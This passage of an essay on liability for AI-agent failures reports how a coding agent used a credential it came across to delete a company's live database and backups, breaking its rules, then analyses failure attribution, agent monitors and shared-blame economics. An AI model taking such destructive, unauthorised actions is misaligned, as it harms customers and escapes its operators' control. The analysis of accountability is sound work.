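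The deletion took nine seconds. It appeared to remove the backups too, because Railway stored them with the volume, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

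Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and by Monday it had recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Much of the harm therefore came from the delay before the right people spoke. Crane had written to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but 30 hours later still did not know whether recovery was possible.

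### What the companies said

Crane called the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" and thought Railway's part was arguably worse than Cursor's. He deferred the question of the model's responsibility. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, many people on X replied that PocketOS was just as much to blame. Crane then accepted that keeping a live key on a company computer had been a mistake, but he compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver had paid for and the manufacturer never installed (PC Gamer's *Here we go again*). The comparison is good, but it also supports his critics, since a driver can be at fault for the crash while the manufacturer is at fault for the injuries.

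Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and had called an old part of Railway's system. Abdelwahab, a colleague, conceded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command through the API, Railway's interface for software, deleted it at once. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API so that an "overeager agent" could no longer destroy data with one request (Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026)).

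Crane and Railway disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or even one environment, but that the screen for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both have a point. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live data. But PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its services, and the project tokens Abdelwahab described still let a program delete things within the project or environment they cover.

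Cursor and Anthropic said nothing publicly in the days that followed, though ABC News asked both for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also noted that neither had addressed its part in the deletion. Crane quoted Cursor's documentation, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could block commands liable to damage live systems. The failure of an advertised protection would be a stronger complaint against Cursor than a mistake by its agent.

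When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treated this as a confession, but it is weak evidence. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains, a model generates text from patterns in its training and from the conversation, and it may tell an angry user what the user expects to hear. The rule that the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, though a sensible engineer would have understood the rule's purpose.

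### Scoring the chain

PocketOS could have kept the token off the computer, Cursor could have required approval for the command, a more cautious model would have stopped to ask, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Any one of these would probably have prevented the loss, so the four companies each score 1. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as the deployer (AI Incident Database), but this means only that PocketOS was using the system and does not make it more of a cause than the others.

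Fault has to separate them, and an earlier accident at Railway helps show how. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API and lost a live database. A person made that mistake. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether any copy survived. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made on the website.

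Railway therefore had a warning that customers could lose live data this way, and it already had a remedy that it could extend to the API within days, so its fault is fairly clear. PocketOS was also at fault for leaving the token on the computer and for having no recent backup of its own, although it had less reason to suspect what the token could do. Cursor's fault depends on what its guardrails were supposed to catch, which it has not explained. Anthropic's fault depends on how often its model does such things and what the company knew about that, and neither is public.

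AI agents do not behave the same way every time, so it matters how often the model does such things. Without the token, the agent might have asked for help or found another key. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. It defines a party's causal contribution as the chance of the harm as events unfolded, minus the chance if that party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised and everything else had stayed the same.

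Suppose investigators restarted the agent 1,000 times from the moment it encountered the mismatched credential, and it destroyed the live data in 40 of those runs. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Change | Runs that destroy the data | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 40 | – | – |
| PocketOS removes the token | 15 | 25 | 20% |
| Cursor requires approval for deletions | 0 | 40 | 32% |
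| Anthropic supplies a more cautious model | 20 | 20 | 16% |
| Railway delays deletions | 0 | 40 | 32% |

The contributions add up to 125, although only 40 runs failed, for the same reason that scores of 1 add up to 4. Hu and colleagues turn contributions into shares only for parties that should have foreseen the harm. If Anthropic could not have foreseen this one, they would assign its 16% to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and did not.

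The scheme's advantage is that no company can escape responsibility by blaming the others. Its weakness is that it treats foresight as all or nothing, so one disputed finding moves a company's share from 16% to zero. The shares also add up to 100% by definition, so the total doesn't show how much responsibility there is to divide.

### Finding the faulty agent in a group

The PocketOS deletion involved one agent and one destructive command. Companies also run groups of agents, in which one may plan, another write code and a third check the result. A failed task can leave hundreds of messages, and somebody has to work out which agent went wrong and when.

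*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, the first large test of whether AI could trace failures automatically. The benchmark contains records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned failure into success, which is a version of the but-for test.

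They then had language models read each record all at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly narrow the search to one half. The best accuracy was about 54% for naming the agent and 14% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than guessing at random.

Much of the early progress came from changing how models were prompted. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) told the model to infer the hidden cause of the failure, imagine a correction at a particular step, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On the same benchmark, this method found the right step in about 47% of the failures of automatically designed systems and 29% of those of hand-built ones. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so these early results don't show what AI can do at the end of 2026.

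In a chain, correcting any one of several steps would have saved the task, but the benchmark counts only the earliest as the right answer. At the pumping station that would be the supplier, whose untested controller was probably the first link. A rule that picked the last chance to prevent the failure would name the worker instead. Better models do not remove this difficulty, because a model could match the experts' answers every time and still be following a convention about whom to name.

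Hu and colleagues tried to spot failures while the agents were still working. They converted records of agents' actions into a standard form, trained small monitoring programs on past successes and failures, and tested them on four benchmarks, including web browsing and command-line work. The trained monitors did much better than chance, and better than a language model not trained for the task. Some are simple enough for a person to inspect. In the web tasks, the failure risk was 86% for runs in which the agent went back to the home page early and about 10% for runs in which it was entering login details.

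Such warnings are valuable because an operator could stop the agent in time. But a warning sign does not necessarily cause the failure, and an agent may return to the home page because it is already lost. Hu and colleagues blamed one warning state, a badly aimed search, on the developer who had failed to set limits on the search tool. Their judgement is plausible, but a lawyer for the tool's developer could offer another.

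### The records that attribution needs

Investigators need evidence to do any of this. Hu and colleagues use the term "provenance" for a record of where an action came from, including the instruction, data, model and permissions behind it. Four kinds of record matter most, and the PocketOS case shows how several companies may hold parts of them.

An identity record would show who or what acted. Railway's API accepted the agent's command because the token was valid, just as it would have accepted one from a person's script. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that the system could distinguish the two. If Crane had not said that an agent sent the command, Railway might have taken the deletion for an ordinary customer mistake like the one on 13 April.

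Permission records show what the actor was allowed to do and who allowed it. In the PocketOS case, a useful record would include the options Railway's screen offered when somebody created the token, because the dispute is largely about whether a reasonable customer would have understood them.

Logs record what happened and in what order. Railway had a record of the command it received, but the steps that led to that command took place in Cursor, on PocketOS's computer, with Anthropic's model. To test whether a different model would have behaved better, an investigator would have to restart the agent from the same point, which would also require the exact instructions, files and model version. Companies often update their models and tools, so a faithful replay may be impossible after a few months.

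Provenance links these records, so an investigator can trace a deletion back to the request that set it off. Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a separate service that uses short-lived tokens and lets customers choose which projects an agent can reach. This should make an agent's actions easier to trace. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use.

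Failures are harder to trace when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. A company that runs all the agents can collect every log itself. In a shared system it depends on its partners for some of the logs, and on the open internet it may not know who the other agent belongs to. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. Probably no single organisation can collect all the evidence about such failures either.

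### Why a company may prefer not to know

The FAA's dispute with L3Harris and California's dispute with OpenAI were both partly about access to existing records. A company can avoid such disputes by never creating the records.

A careless company can save money by not keeping logs. Suppose it faces ten claims of $1 million each and was at fault in six. With full logs, the claimants would win those six and the company would pay $6 million. If it kept no logs and the claimants could prove only two, it would pay $2 million, saving $4 million plus the cost of storage.

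A careful company may gain from logs. If it was at fault in only one of the ten cases, but juries without evidence would wrongly find against it in two others, logs save it $2 million. Customers and insurers could eventually treat missing logs as a bad sign, but only if they can compare suppliers before a failure, and few can.

The law only partly addresses missing logs. American courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the company that lost it, but federal courts require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule generally applies once a company should have expected a lawsuit, so it does little about logs that never existed.

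Hu and colleagues make a similar point about testing. Checking how separately written tools behave together benefits everyone who uses the combination, but the company that does the testing pays for it. Unless testing is required, each company's cheapest choice is to test nothing. They propose judging companies by what a reasonably informed company in the same role should have anticipated, so a supplier could no longer defend itself by showing that its own documentation was too thin to reveal the risk.

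Hu and colleagues acknowledge that record-keeping would favour large companies, but reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than lack of records does. They support this with research on self-driving cars, which does little to address the concern for a company as small as PocketOS. Logs of an agent's work can also contain passwords and customers' personal data, so keeping them gives thieves another target. But a short record of which agent acted, with which token and on whose instruction, would be cheap to keep and need not contain any customer data.

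## The argument that shared blame weakens the incentive to be careful

PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could each have prevented the loss of the database, and afterwards each could point to the other three. It is natural to suspect that companies in that position take less care than a company that would have to bear the whole loss alone. The suspicion rests on four premises:

1. People and companies take more care when they expect a failure to cost them more, whether in damages, fines, customers or jobs.
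2. When several parties share the blame for a failure, each expects to pay less than it would alone.
3. Nothing else makes up the difference.
4. More blame brings more safety.

If all four premises are true, spreading blame across many parties makes failures more likely. Theory cannot show whether people respond to blame this way or whether something else keeps them careful. But it can test the claim about sharing, because what each party expects to pay depends mostly on liability rules. Sharing lowers that expected cost under some rules but not others.

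### One company and one possible failure

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a standard economic model of accidents, in which a party chooses how much to spend on precaution and spending more makes an accident less likely. In a simple version, a company runs a system whose failure would cost the public $100 million. If the company spends $x million on precaution, the probability of failure is 1/(1+x). Failure is certain if it spends nothing, and the probability falls to 50% at $1 million and 10% at $9 million.

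The total cost to society is the company's spending on precaution plus the expected loss, or x + 100/(1+x) in millions. It is lowest at x = 9, where a small increase in precaution would reduce the expected loss by the same amount. The expected loss is then 10 million and the total is 19 million. If the company spends 19 million instead, the chance of failure falls to 5%, but the total rises to 24 million.

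A company that has to pay the whole loss will choose to spend $9 million on precautions. If it pays only a quarter, it minimises x + 25/(1+x) and spends $4 million. Its own expected cost falls from $19 million to $9 million, but the probability of failure rises to 20% and the total expected cost rises to $24 million. If a contract caps its liability at $5 million, it spends about $1.2 million, the probability of failure is about 45% and the total expected cost is about $46 million. Real caps can be even lower relative to the loss, as CrowdStrike's may be.

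Shavell points out that such a company may also enter a business that isn't worth having. Suppose the company with the $5 million cap earns $10 million before precautions and damages. It expects to spend about $3.5 million on both, leaving a profit of about $6.5 million, while other people's expected losses that it will never repay come to about $42 million. Even with ideal precautions, the system would cost $19 million to run and produce only $10 million, so nobody should run it.

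### How a negligence rule changes the sums

These examples use strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard, which is 9 in this model. A company that spends 9 on care meets the standard and owes nothing.

A company that would have to pay the full loss does much better to comply, since carelessness would cost it more than 19 in precautions and expected damages. If it would have to pay only a quarter of the loss, its best careless choice is to spend 4 on precautions and expect to pay 5 in damages, a total of 9, so it has no reason to prefer care. With the cap, carelessness costs about 3.5 and is clearly cheaper than complying.

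| What the company pays if the system fails ($ million) | Precaution if it always has to pay | Total cost to society | Cheapest careless choice under a negligence rule | Does it spend 9 under a negligence rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 19 | over 19 | Yes |
| 36 | 5 | about 22 | 11 | Yes |
| 25 | 4 | 24 | 9 | Indifferent |
| 5 | 1.2 | about 46 | about 3.5 | No |

The company that would pay 36 spends only 5 on care under strict liability, but it still spends 9 under a negligence rule, because spending that much lets it avoid the payment altogether. Shavell proved more generally that, as the amount a party can lose falls, it continues to take proper care for longer under a negligence rule than under strict liability, but eventually stops. In this model, it stops when the amount it can lose falls below a quarter of the loss, however large the loss is.

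The court also has to find out that the company was careless. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who never reach court from injurers who cannot pay. A company that courts catch half the time expects to pay half as much, and this reduction multiplies with the reduction from sharing blame. In this model, a company stays careful only if its share of the loss times its chance of being caught is at least a quarter. A company that bears the whole loss will be careful even if courts catch only one careless company in four, but one that bears half the loss must face at least a one-in-two chance, and one that bears a quarter must be certain of being caught. Courts can make up for a low chance of detection by raising damages, but higher damages have no effect on a company that would already have to pay everything it has.

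### Holmstrom's result on teams

Courts and regulators often know that a system failed without knowing who was careless. Employers face a similar problem when they can see what a team produced but not how hard each member worked. The economist Bengt Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if the members divide everything the team produces among themselves, no division will lead all of them to work as hard as would be best for the team. The intuition, as Rasmusen puts it in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987), is that a member who slacks keeps the whole benefit of slacking, while the whole team shares the loss.

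Sharing a loss works the same way. Suppose four companies run the system together, the probability of failure is 1/(1+X), where X is their combined spending on precautions in millions, and a court can see only that the system failed. The best combined spending is still 9 million. But if each company pays a quarter of the loss, a company that spends another million on precautions gets only a quarter of the benefit, so combined spending stops at 4 million.

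No way of dividing the loss among the four companies gives all of them enough incentive to be careful. Spending on precautions is at its best level when another million from any of the four would reduce the expected loss by exactly one million. Each company will spend that much only if it bears the entire loss, which is impossible for all four if their payments together equal the loss. Putting the entire loss on one company works if that company can take all the precautions itself. At the pumping station no party could have, since the water company could not rewrite the supplier's software.

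A rule with sudden jumps, such as a large penalty as soon as results fall below a target, does not help either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's proof, explains why. Nobody knows who slacked, so the punishment must be large enough to deter each member. With four members, the punishments must total about four times what one member gained by slacking. But the team's output has fallen by only about the amount of that gain, so the members cannot lose enough by dividing what is left.

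Holmstrom's solution was to drop the requirement that the companies' payments add up to the victims' loss. If the system fails, each of the four companies pays the full $100 million. The victims receive $100 million and an outsider, such as the state, receives the other $300 million. The last million each company spends on precaution then reduces its expected payment by a million, so combined spending rises to $9 million. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) calls the outsider a "budget-breaker" and gives a venture capitalist as an example. With a 10% chance of failure, the outsider expects to collect $30 million, which it could return through lower licence fees. This would not weaken the incentive as long as the discount was the same whether or not the system failed.

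This is a good reason not to dismiss fines paid to the government, such as the penalties California wants from OpenAI. They do not compensate Hugging Face, but they can create an incentive to be careful that dividing the damages cannot. Rasmusen notes that the team members will want to cancel the punishment once it is due, so an outsider must have an interest in collecting it, and that outsider then gains when the team fails. A national treasury is a fairly safe choice because the officials who oversee the system do not keep the money.

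Rasmusen also showed that a team can do without the outsider if its members dislike risk strongly enough or have enough to lose. Under what he called a scapegoat contract, a team that falls short punishes one member at random and gives the proceeds to the others. He found that punishing everyone except one randomly chosen member works in even more cases.

The scapegoat contract does not justify blaming whoever is nearest, because it works only if everyone fears being chosen. In a moral crumple zone, everyone can guess beforehand that the person at the controls will be chosen. Managers and suppliers then have little to fear, and the person who fears punishment may have no power to prevent the failure.

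### Collecting the whole loss from one party

Joint and several liability addresses the problem through damages instead of fines. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, define it as a rule that lets a victim collect the full damages from any defendant found liable, even if only one is. Under several-only liability, each losing defendant pays only its own share. Many places combine joint and several liability with a right of contribution, which lets a defendant that paid more than its share recover the excess from the others.

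Suppose courts can now see how much care each of the four companies took, expect each to spend 2.25 million (a quarter of the best total), and make a careless company pay only for the extra loss its carelessness caused. If three companies comply and the fourth spends nothing, the expected loss rises from 10 million to about 12.9 million. Under joint and several liability, the fourth company would owe the extra 2.9 million, so it would save money by spending the 2.25 million on care. Under several-only liability with equal shares, it would owe only about 0.7 million, so it would save money by being careless. Kornhauser and Revesz attribute the difference to the careful companies' shares, which the victim cannot collect from anyone under several-only liability.

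Golding's FTC working paper *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (1982) gives a short proof that the four companies would not all choose to be careless and share the loss. If every company preferred to be careless, each would expect to pay less for its precautions and its share of the loss than it would pay to comply. Their total precautions and expected loss would then come to less than the cost of proper precautions. This is a contradiction, because proper precautions are the ones that make precautions plus expected loss as small as possible. In the worked model, four careless companies that share the loss equally would spend 1 million each on precautions and expect to pay 5 million each for the loss. Any of them would save money by spending 2.25 million on proper precautions instead.

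Golding's proof holds however the careless companies divide the loss, as long as together they pay all of it. So sharing the loss can lower the amount each company expects to pay for carelessness and still leave every company with enough reason to be careful.

This conclusion holds only under a negligence rule. Kornhauser and Revesz show that under strict liability, solvent companies behave the same way whether liability is joint or several, and take too little care in both cases. This is because the other companies pay for part of the harm that each one's carelessness adds, as in Holmstrom's model of teams.

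In the United States, Nevada and Oregon generally use several-only liability for negligence but keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites these exceptions as a precedent for a new one covering careless deployers and users of generative AI. In its experiments, mock jurors shifted some of the fault from the AI system to its user, who may have much less money, so victims would recover less under several-only liability. The jurors did not seem inclined to invent fault for an innocent company so that the victim would be paid, which answers one common worry about joint and several liability. The paper accepts that the exception might slow the adoption of AI but considers it worthwhile.

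### Defendants without enough money

Shavell's main point was that a company's assets work like a liability cap. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000. A startup with $5 million that runs agents on other companies' systems therefore has the same incentive to be careful as the company with the $5 million cap, even if no contract limits its liability.

Liability insurance is only a partial remedy. The person with $30,000 has little reason to buy full cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. If the law makes insurance compulsory, the result depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions its customers take. If it can, it will charge careless customers more, so customers will take proper care. If it cannot, a fully insured customer has no financial reason to take any care, which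 is worse than leaving that customer uninsured with $30,000 at stake.

*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes joint and several liability as making a solvent defendant the insurer of an insolvent one. The risk that one defendant cannot pay moves from the victim to the other defendants. This is good for victims and often makes the solvent defendant more careful, but it can backfire because one party's insolvency can make another behave as if it were insolvent too, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect.

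For example, a cloud company and a penniless startup run a service together, and both are strictly liable for its failures. A failure is certain, and it will cause $80 million in damage if the cloud company is careful and $140 million if it isn't. If the company is careless, its owners can take out an extra $25 million in dividends that no court can recover. After that the company has $70 million.

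If each partner owes half, the cloud company pays 40 million when it is careful and 70 million when it is careless. The extra 30 million exceeds the 25 million in dividends, so it takes care. Under joint and several liability it owes the startup's half as well, and it loses all of its 70 million whether or not it is careful, so the owners take the dividends.

The comparison reverses if the cloud company has $200 million and carelessness is worth $40 million to its owners. Carelessness would then be worthwhile under several-only liability, where it adds $30 million to the company's bill, but not under joint and several liability, where it adds $60 million. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better when some defendants have limited money. The reversal does not arise in the model with a fixed loss of $100 million, because there a larger bill can only make a company more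 careful.

### When sharing does no harm

Sharing blame does not weaken the incentive to be careful if the careless parties pay the whole loss between them, have the money to do so, and face a court that can recognise carelessness and requires the right amount of care from each party. Dillbary's *Tortfest* (2013) illustrates the last condition with four bystanders, any one of whom could prevent an expected harm of $100 by spending $60. If the law requires all four to act and divides the damages equally, each would rather pay $25 than spend $60, so nobody acts.

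Golding's proof does not cover the bystanders because it assumes that the court asks for the cheapest set of precautions, which here means that one person acts. Asking all four to act would cost $240 to prevent a harm of $100. A court can easily make the mistake of asking everyone to act after an infrastructure failure, because it is clear in hindsight that several parties could each have stopped it. If the court ruled that each of the four companies in the worked model should have spent 9 million itself, each could spend 1 million, expect to pay 5 million and still be better off than if it had spent the 9 million.

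Older writing recommended putting liability on one obvious party, such as whoever could prevent the accident most cheaply. Dillbary thinks this is sometimes unnecessary, because less precaution can be the better result. Suppose campers must each spend $40 to keep their fires from merging and destroying a $90 cabin. Two careless campers would expect to pay $45 each, so both spend the $40. Three would expect to pay $30 each, so none of them does. Precautions for all three would cost $120, which is more than the cabin is worth, and the camping is worth $50 to each of them, which together is also more than the cabin. The argument fits cases where every party must pay for its own version of the same precaution, but it fits a national blackout badly because the loss is far larger than the cost of another check.

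Parties can also bargain. The bystanders could agree to contribute $15 each, if reaching agreement were easy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives an example, a model in which companies build products on a provider's AI and pay by usage. In the model, when the law makes the provider liable for accidents at those companies, the provider raises its fees enough to cover the cost, and no one's investment in safety changes. If that is right, where the law first places the loss matters less than lawyers think. But the provider must be able to estimate the accident cost and include it in the price. It also cannot reward a customer's precautions if it cannot see them, and the customer with the weakest finances may pass the risk to the public.

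### When an AI agent obscures who was careless

AI agents most threaten the condition that courts can recognise carelessness. After the PocketOS deletion, companies held much of the evidence a court would have needed and did not publish it. Golding found that sharing blame still gives good incentives when courts measure care with some error, but only if the error is not too large. When it is very large, spending more on precaution hardly changes the chance that a court will find a company careless, so the company has little reason to do it.

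In the worked model, a company that bears a quarter of the loss and expects courts to recognise its carelessness 40% of the time expects to pay a tenth of the loss. It would spend about 2.2 million on care, and the system would have about a 32% chance of failing. The incentive is also weak if courts sometimes blame careful companies as well as clearing careless ones. If courts are no more likely to blame a careless company than a careful one, being careful no longer protects a company from blame after a failure, and the negligence rule becomes strict liability for a share of the loss.

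Companies can make this worse by keeping few logs and by hiding what they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, firms and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and hide forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence. It says there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

Joint and several liability does not fix this, because the victim must first prove that somebody was careless. If the evidence cannot single out any of the four companies, the victim collects nothing. The but-for test can also leave the victim with nothing. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* warns that the test can mislead when several parties were careless. The test would clear the operators of two agents that each misconfigured the same service, just as it would clear the two contractors with wrong cut-out settings.

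Sharing also works better when a party's share rises with its carelessness. Golding showed that this matters most when the companies know more than the court about what precautions cost, which is almost always true of a model developer. He gives the example of two hunters who injured a bystander. If one fired twice and the other once, the first should pay two-thirds. With an AI agent, the shares may instead depend on who is visible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while whoever designed the memory or search component that misled the agent is not. The supervisor's share then stays the same however well they work, and the designer's stays at zero.

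Rules that depend only on the outcome work much better when an agent hides who was careless, because the outage is still visible. Cooter and Porat (2004), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, designed one for river pollution. Two factories discharge 150 units each and three discharge 100 each, for a total of 600. The regulator can measure the total but not each factory's share, so it sets a target of 500 and makes every factory liable for the whole excess. Each factory would have to pay for all 100 excess units, so they cut the total to 500 and none of them pays anything.

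A regulator could apply the same rule to hours of interruption in a year, which it can measure without reading an agent's logs. The rule would work badly for rare disasters, because a regulator can't tell from a single blackout whether its probability was 10% or 50%. The companies may have done everything right and been unlucky. Holmstrom's fines can handle rare failures because they charge each company for the failure itself, but each of the four would owe $100 million at once. A company with only $5 million would treat that as a fine of $5 million.

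## Evidence on whether liability and blame make systems safer

The worked model assumes that companies take more care when a failure would cost them more, but real companies might not. National blackouts are too rare to test this assumption, so economists have looked for places where accidents are common and lawmakers changed the rules at a known time. Two of the better tests come from American maternity wards and oil tankers.

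### Malpractice law and births

Between 1989 and 2001, 25 US states changed their rules on injury lawsuits. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used these changes to study how doctors respond to the threat of being sued. They took a tenth of the birth records from those states and compared births in the same county before and after each change, adjusting for each state's own trend and for differences between mothers, such as age and education.

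Two of the changes are relevant to shared blame. Some states capped damages for pain and suffering, at an average of about $474,000. Others limited joint and several liability, so that a patient could collect the full damages only from a defendant who was at least half responsible.

| Change in the law | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications | Complications a doctor can hardly prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
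| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | up about 5% | up about 6% | no effect |
| Limit on joint and several liability | down about 7% | down about 13% | no effect |

Caps increased complications, as the model would predict, since doctors with less to fear took less care. The increase in Caesareans is more surprising, because people often assume that doctors perform them to protect themselves from lawsuits. Caesareans paid about twice as much as ordinary deliveries, so Currie and MacLeod think many doctors already had a reason to operate too often, and that fear of being sued held them back.

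Currie and MacLeod explain the other result by who pays the damages. When a doctor and a nurse both made mistakes, the patient could collect everything from the hospital, so a careless doctor might escape part of the cost. A careful doctor might also have to pay for a nurse's mistake. After a state limited joint liability, each defendant's expected payment depended more on its own conduct. Currie and MacLeod assumed this in their model and did not measure it, but the birth records are consistent with it.

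This supports the claim that sharing blame weakens care, at least when a party's share does not depend on its own conduct. It fits poorly with the theory that joint and several liability gives careless parties a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule, though hospitals may seldom have found it worth the trouble to recover their overpayments from doctors.

The timing of the changes in behaviour makes the study more convincing. Doctors performed fewer Caesareans in the year before a state's highest court struck down a cap. They had reason to, because patients they had already treated could sue without the cap once it fell. New caps did not apply to earlier births, and doctors did not react to them in advance.

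Neither reform changed the scores hospitals give newborns for their condition at birth. The estimated effect of caps on complications became uncertain when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

Later research supports the finding on joint liability better than the one on caps. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence. Limits on joint liability improved the quality of obstetric care in six results, had no detectable effect in three and never made it worse, although the six came from only four studies. Most studies of caps found no detectable effect on patients' health, and the review concluded that caps generally do no harm. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals gain from caps. The review does report the contrary findings, and warns that "no detectable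 effect" can mean a study was too imprecise to find one. It also notes that few of the studies correct for a recently discovered bias in comparing states that change their laws at different times.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) is one of the studies with contrary findings. It compared hospitals in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals elsewhere, and found that preventable patient injuries generally became more common after the caps.

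The evidence on drivers is weaker still. After nearly a dozen studies, researchers disagree about whether the threat of a lawsuit makes drivers more careful, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Drivers already have a strong reason to be careful, because a crash can kill them. A company that runs a cloud service or a payment network bears much less of the harm it can cause, so liability should affect its behavior more.

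The evidence therefore gives moderate support to the premise that people take more care when a failure would hurt them more, but the harm need not be financial. Malpractice insurance pays almost every claim against a doctor, and the premium does not depend on the doctor's own record. A lawsuit still takes up the doctor's time and causes worry, and it damages the doctor's reputation because any payment goes into a national database that hospitals can search. Infrastructure companies have insurance too, but their customers have no similar database for looking up a supplier's past carelessness.

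### Oil spills before and after 1990

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal limit on shipowners' liability from $150 per gross ton to $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever was greater, with no limit for gross negligence. For a tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez, the limit rose from about $14 million to about $114 million. The Act also led to stricter inspections and response plans, and it required double hulls on all tankers in US waters by 2015.

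Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, counted spills from tankers and barges in US waters from 1976 to 2004. Their model controlled for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil, since owners may look after a valuable cargo better. They estimated about 63% fewer spills of over 10,000 gallons per year after the Act, apart from any effect of double hulls. The model predicted 26 such spills in 2004 had the Act not passed, compared with the five that occurred.

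The 63% combines the effects of higher liability, inspections and response plans, which were introduced together, with those of anything else that changed from 1991. The model doesn't estimate the effect of liability separately. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) listed several other influences, including inspections by the countries whose ports the tankers used and audits by the companies that hired them.

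Spills were also becoming rarer everywhere. ITOPF (2026), an organisation that advises shipowners on spills, counts about seven medium and large tanker spills a year worldwide in this decade, a small fraction of the number in the 1970s. The Act may have contributed to this decline, because other countries adopted double hulls after the United States proposed them. But the prediction of 26 spills relies on 15 years of data from before the Act, and it implies that American spills would have increased while spills elsewhere declined. Homan and Steiner had also worked for the US Coast Guard, which wrote the rules under the Act.

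Higher liability can also encourage evasion. A year after the Act passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* reported that tanker owners were finding ways to shield themselves from liability, and that industry officials thought some of these could make spills more likely. Shipowners commonly put each tanker in a separate company that owns nothing else, deliberately creating the kind of defendant Shavell described, one without enough money to pay damages. The Act partly countered this by requiring owners to carry insurance up to the new limit.

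Liability probably contributed to the fall in American spills, but how much cannot be determined from the data. The data are better evidence for the combination of liability, insurance and inspection than for liability alone.

### What the market did to CrowdStrike

Customers and investors can punish a careless company without going to court. If they punish it heavily enough, liability caps matter less because companies have another reason to be careful. CrowdStrike is a good case to examine because the courts have so far made it pay very little for the July 2024 crash.

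CrowdStrike's shares fell 36%, from about $343 at the close on the day before the outage to a low of $217.89, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike claws back market value after triggering largest IT outage in history*. But by 18 June 2026 the price was $684.86, according to MarketBeat's *Analysts See Growth in CrowdStrike Stock Despite July Setback*, so shareholders who kept their shares had roughly doubled their money.

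Some of the fall in CrowdStrike's share price may have reflected only expected legal costs. Resources, the magazine of a research institute on environmental economics, notes that share prices also fall after news of oil and chemical spills, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they fall by more than the expected penalties and cleanup costs. If they do not, the fall adds no punishment beyond liability. CrowdStrike's shares recovered as investors learned that few customers were leaving and that the claims were smaller than feared.

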